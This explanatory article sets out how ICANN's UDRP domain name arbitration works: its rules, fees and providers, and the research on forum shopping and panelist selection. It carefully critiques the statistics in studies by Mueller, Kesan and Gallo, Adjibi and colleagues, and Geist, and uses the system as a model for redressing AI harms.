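# What fast private arbitration of domain name disputes teaches about redress for AI harms

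## How does the domain name dispute system work?

The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets a trademark owner win an internet domain name from its holder without going to court. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system, adopted it in 1999. ICANN approves outside organisations, called providers, which administer the cases and appoint the panelists who decide them. Five providers issued 8,476 decisions in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026), and a decision typically arrives about two months after the complaint. Anyone designing a cheap, high-volume way to redress harms caused by AI systems would also have to settle who chooses the decision-maker and who pays, and more than 25 years of UDRP cases show how one arrangement works.

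### Names, trademarks and cybersquatting

A domain name is an internet address such as example.com, made up of a top-level domain (.com) and at least one further label (example). Companies called registrars, such as GoDaddy and Namecheap, sell registrations to the public. Each name can have only one holder worldwide, and registrars sell it to whoever asks first, without checking whether the buyer has any claim to the word. The buyer only has to declare that, to their knowledge, the registration infringes nobody's rights. Several firms can own trademarks on the same word, for different goods or in different countries, but only one of them can have the .com name.

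In the 1990s domain names were cheap and easy to get, and some people registered ones that resembled well-known trademarks, hoping to sell them to the trademark owners. This practice is called cybersquatting. The term also covers using a lookalike name to divert a company's customers. Most phishing emails, which impersonate a bank or an employer, now depend on lookalike names.

Courts can deal with cybersquatters, but litigation is slow and expensive. According to ICANN's *Revised Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) Status Report* (2022), a suit under the American anti-cybersquatting statute costs between $20,000 and $1 million, and domain name litigation takes six months to three years. The statute allows damages of up to $100,000, which may be less than the legal fees. It also helps only claimants whose cases have substantial ties to the United States, whereas the trademark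 owner, registrar and domain holder may be in three different countries, some with no specific law on cybersquatting. NIPC Branding's *Domain Name Disputes*, a British barrister's account, says that many businesses found it simpler to pay the cybersquatter.

In 1998 the US government asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, to work out an alternative. WIPO reported in April 1999, ICANN's board adopted the policy that August, and in December WIPO received the first case, World Wrestling Federation Entertainment against Michael Bosman. ICANN limited the UDRP to abusive registrations and left other disputes, such as one between two companies that both own trademarks for the same name, to the courts.

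### Why a domain name holder cannot refuse

The system's authority comes from contracts. ICANN accredits registrars on condition that they apply the UDRP and write it into their agreements with customers. Anyone who registers a .com name therefore agrees in advance to answer trademark owners' complaints, and cannot avoid this by changing registrar, because every accredited registrar uses the same clause. About 45 country-code domains have also adopted the UDRP. Hornle (2008), in *The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Procedure*, called this a regulatory scheme "implemented by a chain of contracts" and thought the name holder's consent was in no sense voluntary. The contracts exist for the benefit of trademark owners, who need not be party to any of them.

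### What the complainant must prove

The party that brings the case is the complainant and the domain name holder is the respondent. The text of the policy, which ICANN reprinted in ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026), requires the complainant to prove all of the following:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
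2. The respondent has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The respondent registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The similarity test is the easy part. Panels normally accept it when the domain name contains the whole trademark.

Legitimate interest is harder because the complainant has to prove that the respondent has none. Panels therefore ask the complainant for an initial showing, after which the respondent has to produce evidence. A respondent can point to a genuine business that used the name before the dispute, to being commonly known by the name, or to fair and noncommercial use. Somebody who registers "apple" to sell apples may have a legitimate interest, but somebody who registers it to sell computers does not.

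The policy gives examples of bad faith but leaves the list open. They include registering a name chiefly to sell it to the trademark owner for more than it cost, and drawing visitors to a website by confusing them about who runs it. Some panels have also counted holding a name without using it as bad faith. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so a panelist has to find only that a fact is more likely true than not. This leaves a good deal to the panelist's judgement.

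### One case from complaint to transfer

The complainant chooses a provider by sending it the complaint, and the respondent has no say in the choice. The provider then asks the registrar to confirm who holds the name and to lock it. The lock stops the holder from altering the registration details, but the website keeps working throughout. In a 2026 dispute over grinderscape.org, WIPO (2026) received the complaint on 27 May, wrote to the registrar on 1 June and had the holder's details the same day. Under ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013), the registrar has two business days to apply the lock and may not tell the holder about the case until it has done so. A holder with earlier warning could move the name out of reach.

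Once the provider has received the fee and checked the paperwork, it has three days to send the complaint to the domain name's holder. It emails the addresses in the registration record, the postmaster address at the disputed name and any contact address on the website, and it sends a written notice by post or fax. The provider has then met its duty to notify the holder, even if the holder reads none of it.

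The respondent now has 20 days to answer and gets four more on request. Some critics have told ICANN that this is unfair because the complainant could take as long as it liked to prepare. If the respondent does not answer, the case is a default and the panel decides on the complaint alone, though the complainant must still prove its three points.

The provider then appoints a single panelist from its own list within five days, without input from the parties, unless one side has asked for a panel of three. In that case, each side proposes three candidates from any provider's list, and the provider tries to appoint one from each set. For the third seat, the provider offers five names and the parties state their preferences.

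The panel has 14 days to decide. It holds no hearings, even by video, unless it finds the case exceptional, and each party may make only one written submission unless the panel allows more. Decisions give reasons and name the panelist, and the provider must publish them. If the panel finds the complaint itself abusive, it must say so. This is usually called reverse domain name hijacking, which means using the UDRP in bad faith to take a name from its rightful holder. The finding carries no fine. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) reports that panels made it in 1.3 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2025. GigaLaw is an American law practice whose founder also sits as a WIPO panelist.

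The system has no internal appeal. If the complainant wins, the registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. If the respondent sues and sends the registrar proof within that time, the registrar takes no action until the court case ends. The respondent normally has to sue where the registrar has its main office or where the respondent lives, and the complainant accepted one of those jurisdictions when it filed. If no proof of a lawsuit arrives, the registrar transfers the name to the complainant or cancels it, as the panel ordered. If the complainant loses, the registrar lifts the lock and the respondent keeps the name.

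The time limits add up to about seven weeks before the ten-day wait, and actual cases take close to that. ICANN found that cases at Forum, the second-largest provider, took an average of 32 days from formal start to decision between 2013 and 2020. WIPO estimates 60 days for a case with one panelist and 75 for a case with three.

### Remedies and enforcement

A panel can only order the transfer or cancellation of a domain name. It cannot award damages or legal costs to either side. This limit also lets the system work across borders, because the registrar controls the registration and can carry out the order itself. The winner does not need to find a court or pursue the defendant's assets, which is why Hornle described the UDRP as self-enforcing.

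She also pointed out that before 1999 a trademark owner had to sue to get a name, whereas now a holder who loses has to sue to keep it. Few do. When ICANN's staff asked the providers in 2011, Forum knew of fewer than five court challenges a year and the Czech provider knew of none, although providers do not hear of every suit. The small number of challenges does not prove that the decisions are right because, as ICANN conceded, not every losing party can afford to go to court.

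### What a case costs, and who pays

Fees range from about $1,000 to $5,000, depending on the provider, the number of domain names and the size of the panel. The complainant pays the whole fee unless it asked for one panelist and the respondent asks for three, in which case they split the fee equally. The respondent must then send its half with its answer, or the case goes back to a single panelist.

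At WIPO, a case over one to five names costs $1,500 with one panelist, who receives $1,000 while WIPO keeps $500. With three panelists the fee is $4,000. A respondent who wants a say in choosing the panel must pay half of that, $2,000, and cannot recover it, to defend a name that may have cost very little to register. Forum charges exactly twice as much for three panelists as for one, so a complainant whose opponent asks for three pays the same as it would have for one, and the respondent alone bears the extra cost.

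These are the providers' fees only. Lawyers cost extra, though either side may do without one, as the holder of grinderscape.org did.

### The providers

To become a provider, an organisation applies to ICANN with a record of handling such cases, its own supplemental rules and fee schedule, and a list of at least 20 qualified panelists. ICANN had received only eight applications by 2022.

The table lists the five current providers. The fees and the 2013–2020 shares come from ICANN, and the 2025 shares come from GigaLaw. The fees are for the smallest cases, which involve one or a few domain names. The 2013–2020 shares are based on complaints and the 2025 shares on decisions, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

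| Provider | Taking cases since | Fee, one / three panelists | Share of complaints, 2013–2020 | Share of decisions, Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO, Geneva | December 1999 | $1,500 / $4,000 | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Forum, Minneapolis (formerly the National Arbitration Forum) | January 2000 | $1,330 / $2,660 | 32.4% | 29.6% |
| Czech Arbitration Court, Prague | 2008 (approval) | $908 / $2,950 | 5.7% | 10.9% |
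| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre, with offices in Beijing, Hong Kong, Seoul and Kuala Lumpur | February 2002 | $1,300 / $2,800 | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Canadian International Internet Dispute Resolution Centre, Vancouver | November 2019 | $1,050 / $2,520 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

WIPO's share of cases is about the same as it was two decades ago. Hornle found that WIPO had handled 55.9 per cent of all cases concluded by July 2006, and the National Arbitration Forum (now Forum) 42.5 per cent. GigaLaw (2026) put WIPO at about 56.5 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2026. The Czech court, the cheapest provider for a small case with one panelist, has gained share at Forum's expense.

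Three other providers no longer handle cases. eResolution, a North American firm with about 7 per cent of cases in a count from 2000, closed in November 2001 for economic reasons. ICANN dates its approval to October 2000, but it probably started earlier, because FindLaw's early guide, *ICANN Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy*, lists it with WIPO and the National Arbitration Forum but omits the CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution, which ICANN approved in May 2000. The CPR Institute, a group of corporate counsel and large law firms, had registered only 141 cases by July 2006 and withdrew in January 2007. The Arab Center for Dispute Resolution in Amman, which ICANN approved in 2013, received nine complaints in its first eight years. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP provider Arab Center for Domain Name Dispute Resolution no longer active* (2024) reported that by December 2024 ICANN listed the center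 as a former provider and the link to its decisions had stopped working. ICANN requires providers to publish their decisions but does not publish them itself, so decisions can become unavailable when a provider shuts down.

### The incentive problem

The party that starts a UDRP case picks the provider and usually pays the whole fee. A provider that wants more cases therefore has to appeal to trademark owners and their lawyers, who can file the next complaint elsewhere. It gains nothing by appealing to domain name holders, who never choose. Critics fear that this leads to forum shopping, in which complainants choose a provider for the outcome they expect, and forum selling, in which providers try to attract complainants. Providers can do this harmlessly by lowering fees and deciding cases faster, but they can also do it by favouring complainants in their rulings, which is harmful.

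Carrefour, Amazon, Lego and WhatsApp were among the most active trademark owners in the second quarter of 2025. Because such repeat players appear in many cases, they gain from even a small shift in the odds, which would hardly matter to a person defending a single name. If a provider served these parties at the expense of fair decisions because it depended on their business, that would be capture. The incentive alone does not show that this has happened. Complainants may also pick a provider for its price, speed or reputation, and the panelist decides the case. Hornle thought it extremely difficult to show a link between the provider's incentive and the panelist's ruling. She suggested looking for one in the provider's power to choose who goes on its list of panelists and which of them gets which case.

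## Did trademark owners take their cases to the providers that ruled for them?

In the first year of the UDRP, the provider that ruled against trademark owners most often received about 7 per cent of the cases, and it closed in 2001. Critics took this as evidence of forum shopping. The early figures fit that explanation but also fit others. Win rates at the different providers have since become so similar that complainants now have little to gain by choosing a provider for its rulings. A large study published in 2026 still linked forum shopping to a third of the cases that lawyers file, but its evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

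### The first 621 decisions

Near the end of 2000, Milton Mueller's *Rough Justice* compared the three providers that had decided enough cases to study: WIPO, the National Arbitration Forum (NAF, now called Forum) and eResolution, a Canadian company. Mueller was a Syracuse University professor who also sat as a WIPO panelist. He took the first 700 cases, left out 79 that had ended without a decision, and recorded the result, duration and complainant's country for the other 621. The table gives his results and the fees that applied at the time.

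| Provider | Decided cases | Complainant lost | Average time to decision | Fee for one name | Share of all cases to October 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eResolution | 49 | 49% | 55 days | $750 | 7% |
| NAF | 252 | 19% | 37 days | $750 | 31% |
| WIPO | 320 | 18% | 45 days | $1,000 | 61% |

eResolution's prices should have attracted business. About four-fifths of cases concerned a single name, for which it charged the same as NAF and $250 less than WIPO, and it was the cheapest of the three for cases over two to five names. It was also the slowest, which gave complainants in a hurry a reason to go elsewhere.

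The gap in win rates shown in the table easily outweighs the difference in fees. Complainants won 82 per cent of decided cases at WIPO and 51 per cent at eResolution, a gap of 31 points. If those averages hold for a trademark owner who values a name at $20,000, filing at WIPO is worth 0.31 × $20,000 = $6,200 more than filing at eResolution, and it costs only $250 more. The extra fee is worth paying for any name worth more than about $800 ($250 ÷ 0.31). Complainants had nearly the same odds at NAF as at WIPO, and NAF charged the same fee as eResolution.

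The averages do not hold for every case. Among the first 478 cases, complainants whose opponents defaulted won 78 of 79 decisions at WIPO, 73 of 74 at NAF and 7 of 9 at eResolution. An owner with a strong claim against a cybersquatter who did not respond could expect to win almost anywhere, so owners with doubtful claims had the most to gain from choosing their provider carefully.

Mueller thought the gap came from how panelists read the policy. In his view, many panelists at WIPO and NAF first decided whether the holder was a cybersquatter and then stretched the policy's tests to fit that conclusion, while eResolution's panelists kept closer to the wording. For example, one WIPO panelist found guinness-beer-really-sucks.com confusingly similar to the Guinness trademark. Mueller picked such examples himself, so they illustrate his view but don't test it.

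Panelists at the same provider also disagreed with each other. An angry customer of a car dealer called Quirk registered eight domain names for a website criticising the business. The dealer filed three complaints at NAF, and a different panelist decided each one. Two ordered a transfer, and the third ruled that free speech protected the site. A provider can therefore affect a complainant's odds of winning but cannot guarantee a result.

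### What the regression can show

Complainants might have chosen a provider for its location or speed and changed their odds of winning only by accident. To separate the possible reasons for their choice, Mueller fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a case changes the odds that it was filed with a given provider instead of WIPO.

The result of a case was the strongest predictor of whether it had gone to eResolution or WIPO. The odds that a case had gone to eResolution were 4.1 times as high when the complainant lost as when the complainant won (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 7.8). Duration was a weaker predictor, and cases that took 40 days or more had 2.7 times the odds of having gone to eResolution. The complainant's country made no measurable difference.

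The complainant's country was the strongest factor in the choice between NAF and WIPO, while the result of the case made no significant difference. Complainants from outside the United States brought 27 per cent of the cases, and 77 per cent of them chose WIPO. American complainants brought 92 per cent of NAF's cases. The two providers ruled for complainants about equally often, so complainants could choose between them on other grounds.

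The regression shows that complainants lost more often at eResolution, and that neither their nationality nor the length of the case accounts for the difference. Mueller concluded that the data proved forum shopping "to some degree", and he proposed that registrars, rather than complainants, should choose the provider. His conclusion about forum shopping is stronger than the regression supports, because the regression uses the result of a case to explain the complainant's earlier choice of provider.

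In Mueller's monthly figures, eResolution had only 10 per cent of cases in January and February 2000. Complainants had hardly any decisions to study then, so its record cannot have put them off. Its share moved between 4 and 9 per cent from then until October. WIPO and NAF more likely led early because WIPO had helped to design the system and NAF was an established American arbitration firm. The published loss rates may have hurt eResolution later.

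### Why eResolution closed

According to ICANN's timeline, eResolution became an approved provider in January 2000, at first as part of a consortium. It closed in November 2001, and ICANN (2001) attributed the closure to "economic reasons."

eResolution was much angrier in its own account, reported in Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO*. It said that letting complainants choose the provider had led to forum shopping, and that statistics showing complainants won more often at WIPO had left an impression of bias from which the system never recovered. It also objected to ICANN's approval of WIPO, an agency that exists to promote intellectual property and had contributed the draft of the policy. eResolution's share of cases had shrunk until the fees no longer covered its costs. Its president, Karim Benyekhlef, said the company had been "financing the legitimisation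 of a system we knew badly needed change".

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with eResolution, though his main criticism concerned how providers allocate cases to panelists. *ICANN/UDRP Performance* (Kesan and Gallo, 2003) quotes him listing the company's bankruptcy among the mounting evidence that the system favoured trademark owners. It also quotes Ned Branthover, who wrote for the International Trademark Association, replying that the bankruptcy might have had nothing to do with forum shopping.

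ICANN's explanation and eResolution's can both be true, since a provider with too few cases loses money. Complainants had filed 2,166 cases by the start of November 2000, and eResolution's 7 per cent share came to about 150. At its basic fee of $750, it would have taken in roughly $114,000 in ten months, and it had to pay its panelists from that. The dispute is over why complainants stayed away. Geist's answer fits the loss rates, but eResolution was also slower and less well known than its rivals, and it had few cases even before it had a record of decisions.

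eResolution offered an innocent explanation for its loss rate too. It suggested that more of its respondents contested their cases, perhaps because it made filing an answer online so easy. Mueller's figures for the first 478 cases bear this out in part. Respondents defaulted in 24 per cent of eResolution's cases and in 35 per cent at each of the other two providers. That does not remove the gap, however. In contested cases that reached a decision, the respondent won 11 of 23 at eResolution (48 per cent), 36 of 106 at NAF (34 per cent) and 33 of 113 at WIPO (29 per cent). With only 23 such decisions at eResolution, chance could have produced a difference of this size.

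### The defence of the system

Trademark lawyers and some panelists rejected the charge. M. Scott Donahey, a UDRP panelist, argued against it in a 2001 article with a title describing the policy as "fundamentally fair, but far from perfect".

Branthover's reply to Mueller, published in May 2002, went further. According to Kesan and Gallo, he accused Mueller of misunderstanding the UDRP, reviewing too few cases, and misusing statistics to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. He pointed out that Mueller had not measured how often losing parties challenged decisions in court, and that only a tiny fraction of all domain names were disputed. The association represents trademark owners, so it had an interest in the outcome.

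The association also objected to treating a 50 per cent win rate as normal for a fair process. ICANN designed the UDRP for clear cases of cybersquatting, so complainants should win most of the time. Annette Kur of the Max Planck Institute found some support for this in a 2002 survey of the decisions. In the vast majority of cases, the disputed name was identical to someone else's trademark, contained it or clearly resembled it. Respondents with a plausible claim to the name had a good chance of keeping it.

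That is a sound answer to anyone who infers bias from a high win rate alone, but it doesn't explain why win rates differ between providers. Providers that apply the same policy to similar cases should reach similar results, whatever the right win rate is. Branthover's stronger point, which ICANN also cites, is that complainants may have had other reasons for their choice of provider. Kesan and Gallo set out to test this.

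### Speed against favourable rulings

Jay Kesan, a law professor, and Andres Gallo, an economist, objected that earlier researchers had looked only at results after the event. They modelled the choice itself, on the assumption that a complainant picks whichever provider offers the greatest benefit. The model has the form

P(provider *j*) = exp(*β*·*z*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*β*·*z*ₖ)

where *z* holds the characteristics of each provider and *β* the weight that complainants put on them. The sum below the line runs over all three providers, so the three probabilities add up to one. Kesan and Gallo used two characteristics: the share of recent cases that complainants had won at each provider, and the average time its cases took. They left out price because they judged the differences too small to matter.

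They fitted the model to 2,861 cases from the period when eResolution was still open. The table shows the estimated probability that a complainant chose each provider, and how that probability changed when one characteristic rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference.

| Change | NAF | WIPO | eResolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 26.8% | 68.5% | 4.7% |
| Complainants win more at WIPO | 30.4% | 66.0% | 3.6% |
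| Complainants win more at eResolution | 25.4% | 71.6% | 3.0% |
| NAF becomes slower | 22.1% | 65.8% | 12.1% |
| WIPO becomes slower | 23.8% | 74.1% | 2.0% |
| eResolution becomes slower | 28.1% | 69.9% | 1.9% |

If complainants were chasing favourable rulings, a provider should gain cases when complainants win there more often. In Kesan and Gallo's model, WIPO and eResolution both lost cases when that happened. The results for speed were mostly as expected, since NAF and eResolution lost cases when they slowed down. Kesan and Gallo concluded that speed mattered at least as much as favourable rulings, and that researchers had paid too much attention to bias. Choosing a provider for its speed doesn't harm respondents, provided the faster decisions are equally careful.

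The model is a weak test of Mueller's claim, though. It tracks changes from month to month, whereas eResolution stood out for a steady gap. The model's constant term absorbs any lasting preference for one provider, whether it comes from reputation or from a known record of rulings. eResolution also decided so few cases that its monthly rate of complainant wins swung between 25 and 100 per cent, too erratic for a sensible complainant to read much into. The model explains very little of the variation in choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.024, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

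Speed doesn't fully explain the choice of provider either. Kesan and Gallo found that NAF was the fastest provider and WIPO the slowest over the whole period they studied, yet WIPO had the most cases, and in the model it gained cases when it became slower. Since neither speed nor favourable rulings explains WIPO's lead, the remaining explanations are its reputation and its appeal to complainants outside the United States.

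### The gap closes

Comparing win rates over time requires care because some published figures divide the complainant's wins by the number of decisions, while others divide them by all filings, including cases that were settled or withdrawn. The second method gives lower figures. ICANN used it for the rates by provider that it published in 2022, and took those for 2006 from Hornle. Each rate in the table is the percentage of filings that ended in a transfer or cancellation.

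| Provider | Share of cases, 2006 | Wins per filing, 2006 | Share of cases, 2013–2020 | Wins per filing, 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 55.9% | 66.3% | 57% | 75% |
| NAF / Forum | 42.5% | 74.5% | 32% | 83% |
| Czech Arbitration Court | – | – | 6% | 78% |
| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre | 0.7% | 54.1% | 4% | 84% |
| CPR Institute | 0.9% | 54.2% | – | – |

In 2006, the two providers where complainants won least often still had the fewest cases, but one was an Asian newcomer and the other was the most expensive of the original providers. Even then, WIPO had more cases than NAF, although complainants won less often at WIPO. By 2013–2020, higher win rates no longer went with more cases. The Asian centre had the highest win rate of the four providers but only 4 per cent of the cases, while WIPO had the lowest win rate and well over half the cases.

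ICANN says that complainants' success rate fell from 82 per cent in 2006 to 78 per cent in 2013–2020, but this appears to compare a rate per decision with a rate per filing. Weighting the 2006 rates by each provider's share of cases gives about 70 per cent per filing, so the rate per filing rose. ICANN puts the later rate per decision at about 93 per cent.

The remaining difference between WIPO and Forum also comes mostly from cases that never reached a decision. In *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues counted the published decisions from December 1999 to August 2024. They found none for about 19 per cent of WIPO's cases and 10 per cent of Forum's, chiefly because the parties had settled or withdrawn. Removing the same shares from the 2013–2020 filings raises the win rate to about 92 per cent at both providers, though this correction is rough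 because the periods differ. WIPO may have more settlements because of refunds. In 2000 it gave money back when a case ended early, and NAF did not.

Complainants' win rate per decision has risen at the same time, from 79 per cent in Mueller's sample to over 90 per cent. A rise in defaults could explain most of the increase. Respondents defaulted in 40 per cent of decided cases in Mueller's early data, and WIPO told ICANN in 2008 that the figure was 70 per cent. In 2000, complainants won 98 per cent of default decisions and 67 per cent of contested ones. If those two rates had stayed the same, the rise in defaults would have lifted the overall win rate from 79 to about 88 per cent without any panelist becoming more generous to trademark owners.

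Later researchers who compared market shares with win rates found no clear pattern. Cogburn, Ochieng and Wong (2023) made the most ambitious attempt, using text mining to study 23 years and 75,590 complaints. Adjibi and colleagues describe the results of this and two other recent studies as inconclusive.

The convergence in win rates is good news for respondents only if the providers converged on fair decisions. Mueller warned that complainants would take their cases to providers that ruled for them and abandon the others. If he was right, the surviving providers would have similar win rates because eResolution, which differed, had closed. But the same figures would appear if no provider had ever favoured either side and eResolution had closed because it was small and slow. Market shares after the closure can't show which explanation is correct.

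One small provider does resemble eResolution. At the Canadian centre in Vancouver, complainants win 63 per cent of cases that a single panelist decides and the respondent contests, according to Adjibi and colleagues, compared with more than 70 per cent at every other provider. The centre also has the smallest share of cases, but it started only in November 2019, and its low share may be due only to that. The 63 per cent figure comes from a total of 162 English-language decisions.

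### Did a third of cases involve forum shopping?

Averages for a whole provider could hide forum shopping by individual lawyers. Most trademark owners file only one complaint, but the law firms and brand-protection companies that represent them file repeatedly and can compare results. Adjibi and colleagues, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, therefore studied these representatives. The most active, Nameshield, had handled 2,631 cases, almost three times as many as the busiest trademark owner.

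They trained a language model to extract names, dates and other details from 90,153 decisions in English, about nine-tenths of all published decisions. They then sorted 10,357 representatives into four types by filing pattern.

| Type | Pattern | Cases | Share of represented cases | Cases counted as likely forum shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalists | Always used the same provider | 34,548 | 43.5% | 0 |
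| One-timers | Used another provider once | 4,806 | 6.1% | 0 |
| Brand switchers | Left one provider for another | 1,801 | 2.3% | 355 |
| Opportunists | Kept alternating between providers | 38,230 | 48.2% | 26,622 |
| All | | 79,385 | 100% | 26,977 (34.0%) |

With this method, the researchers could not tell whether loyalists and one-timers responded to results, so they left both groups out of the search. They identified likely forum shoppers differently in each of the other two types.

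The study counted a brand owner that switched providers as a forum shopper if it had lost its last case before moving. This applied to 62 of 218 firms, or 28 per cent. If the moves had been unrelated to results, only 17 to 44 firms should have left after a loss, since complainants lost around 20 per cent of decisions in 2000 and around 8 per cent in 2013–2020. Of the 62, 44 left after their first loss at that provider. This is the study's best evidence of forum shopping, though a firm with hard cases would both lose more often and have more reason to try another provider. The evidence covers 355 cases, less than half of one per cent of the total.

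Almost all of the 34 per cent comes from the opportunists, and the method for them has more steps:

1. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each firm, to predict which provider it would choose for a given case. The inputs were the number of domain names, the locations of the parties, the number of panelists requested, the average duration of the firm's cases and its win rate at each provider over the previous quarter.
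2. They trained each model on the earliest 80 per cent of the firm's cases and tested it on the rest. For firms with at least ten cases the predictions were good, with a median F1 score (which combines missed and false predictions) of 89 per cent.
3. They took the model's estimated probability that the firm would choose a provider and correlated it with the firm's past win rate there.
4. If the correlation was positive and statistically significant, they marked the firm as a likely forum shopper and counted all of its cases.

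The method identified 169 of 291 firms, which had filed 26,622 cases. It again marked about a third of cases since January 2020 (10,378 of 30,465).

The third step is the main problem. Past win rate was one of the model's inputs, so the model's predictions will usually correlate with it to some degree. Suppose a firm ignores past results and sends French clients to WIPO and American clients to Forum. A model fitted to a limited number of cases will still give past win rate some weight because of random patterns in the data, so its predictions will correlate with past win rate anyway. That weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so in the worst case about half of the 291 firms, or 145, would pass the test by luck. The researchers found that 169 passed and do not report how many showed the opposite relationship.

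Geography alone would make this firm easy to predict, so the models' good predictions do not show whether past win rates influenced the choice of provider either. A better test would be to refit each model without past win rate and see whether its predictions get worse.

The correlations are also fairly weak. They average 0.35 among the firms that passed, so past win rate accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the predicted probabilities. Adjibi and colleagues do not explain what value they gave a provider where the firm had filed nothing in the previous quarter. If they used zero, a firm that kept returning to its usual provider out of habit would appear to follow results. The researchers have released their code and data, so others can check this.

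The method further inflates the total by counting every case a marked firm filed. If a firm filed 1,000 cases and past results influenced 50 of them, the method counts all 1,000. The language model's errors also add some uncertainty. It scored 80 per cent overall at identifying the complainant's representative, but only 57 per cent on decisions from the Czech court.

Providers may also influence the choice without offering better odds. WIPO and Forum send out newsletters about their cases, and some providers hold seminars for trademark lawyers. Adjibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this marketing. A firm might respond to it during the same months it happened to be winning. The model also omits changes in fees over time.

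The method could also err in the opposite direction, because it would not detect a loyalist that chose its provider years ago for the provider's rulings and never had a reason to leave. The 34 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is the share of represented cases filed by firms whose choices have some statistical link with their past results. It does not mean that a third of complainants chose a provider in order to win, still less that a third of decisions came out differently because of the choice.

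The study does show that many representatives could shop for a favourable provider. Nearly half of represented cases come from firms that switch back and forth between providers, sometimes within a day, and these firms know their own results at each one. If a provider became noticeably more favourable to trademark owners, they would be among the first to find out.

Trademark owners would now gain little by choosing a provider for its average win rate. If Forum's rate were one percentage point higher than WIPO's, the difference would be worth $200 on the $20,000 name, about as much as Forum's lower fee already saves. The gap between WIPO and eResolution in 2000 was worth $6,200 on the same name. Larger gaps may remain in contested cases, where the result depends more on which panelist decides.

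## Did providers steer cases to sympathetic panelists?

In the early years of the UDRP, the National Arbitration Forum (NAF, now Forum) gave more than half of its single-panelist cases to six people, and complainants won about 95 per cent of the cases those six decided. It is unclear whether NAF favoured these panelists for their rulings or sent them the easy cases because they were quick and available. WIPO spread its cases more widely, and by 2010 its busiest panelists were ruling for complainants less often than most of their colleagues.

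A provider can affect results through its choice of panelists. WIPO stresses in its guide to panel practice that only the outside panelists decide cases. Hornle cites a 2001 case in which a WIPO panelist relied on that division of labour to reject the idea that a provider could be biased at all. But the provider usually appoints the panelist, and the policy does not specify how it should choose.

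### Six panelists at NAF

Ottawa law professor Michael Geist examined which panelists had decided which cases. His *Fair.com?* (2002), first circulated in August 2001, covered all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001. McCullagh's *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001), a mailing-list post, reproduces Geist's summary of the results. Of the 966 cases that NAF had decided with a single panelist, six people had decided 512 (53 per cent), and complainants had won 94 per cent of those 512.

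Geist's evidence on WIPO was thinner. WIPO had decided 1,629 single-panelist cases without giving one to either of two panelists whom observers saw as friendly to domain name holders. Even on a roster of 300, an equal share would have been about five cases each. But two people are a small sample, Geist chose them for their reputation, and they may have been unavailable or turned cases down. He also pointed out that complainants had won at least half the time before all but one of the 104 WIPO panelists with five or more cases. This means little, because if complainants deserve to win four cases in five, very few panelists will fall below half.

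Seven months later, *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse* (Geist, 2002) extended the count to 4,332 decisions. NAF's six busiest panelists now had 56.4 per cent of its single-panelist cases, and complainants won more than 95 per cent of those cases. According to the summary in *ICANN roundup; study says domain name dispute process is biased* (McCullagh, 2002), WIPO's two outsiders still had no cases after 2,250 appointments.

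### How much a 95 per cent win rate proves

A high win rate is not suspicious in itself, since the policy targets clear cases and many respondents default. Some respondents are also habitual offenders. Adjibi and colleagues at Georgia Tech found 446 respondents who had each faced at least ten disputes, 279 of whom had lost every one. Parties who expect a close contest can also ask for three panelists, so panelists who sit alone don't hear some of the hardest cases.

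Complainant win rates that caused alarm in 2001 are now ordinary. Panels ordered transfers in 93.3 per cent of decisions in the third quarter of 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025). At the Czech Arbitration Court, complainants won 97.4 per cent, more than they had won in cases decided by NAF's six busiest panelists.

NAF and other critics told Geist that he should have separated defaults from contested cases. He did so in his update. Defaults made up 54 per cent of all decisions.

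| Complainant's win rate, to February 2002 | WIPO | NAF | eResolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent defaulted | 92% | 98% | 79% |
| Respondent answered | 70% | 69% | 50% |

Geist concluded that defaults made no difference, because eResolution still stood apart from the other two in both rows. But the comparison between NAF and WIPO is more relevant to the charge of steering. A panelist's outlook should matter most when the respondent defends the case, and in those cases complainants did no better at NAF than at WIPO, which used far more panelists. NAF's results differed from WIPO's only when the respondent defaulted.

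Could defaults alone account for the record of the six? Suppose each of them ruled exactly as NAF's panelists did on average, and let *d* be the share of their cases that were defaults. Then

98*d* + 69(1 − *d*) = 95, so *d* = 26 ÷ 29, or about 90 per cent.

The figure for the system as a whole was 54 per cent. If NAF's was the same, its six busiest panelists must have received nearly all of its defaults, and more than nine-tenths of the other panelists' cases must have been contested, which would be remarkably thorough sorting.

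If the six instead had an ordinary mix of cases, the result is just as extreme. They must have ruled for complainants in about 91 per cent of contested cases. NAF's average was 69 per cent, so its other panelists would have had to do so in only about 40 per cent. The gap probably reflects both some sorting of cases by difficulty and some difference in outlook. NAF may also have had more defaults than the other providers, which would make both explanations less extreme. At a default rate of 70 per cent, for instance, the other panelists' cases would have been 56 per cent contested. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

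### What happens when nobody answers

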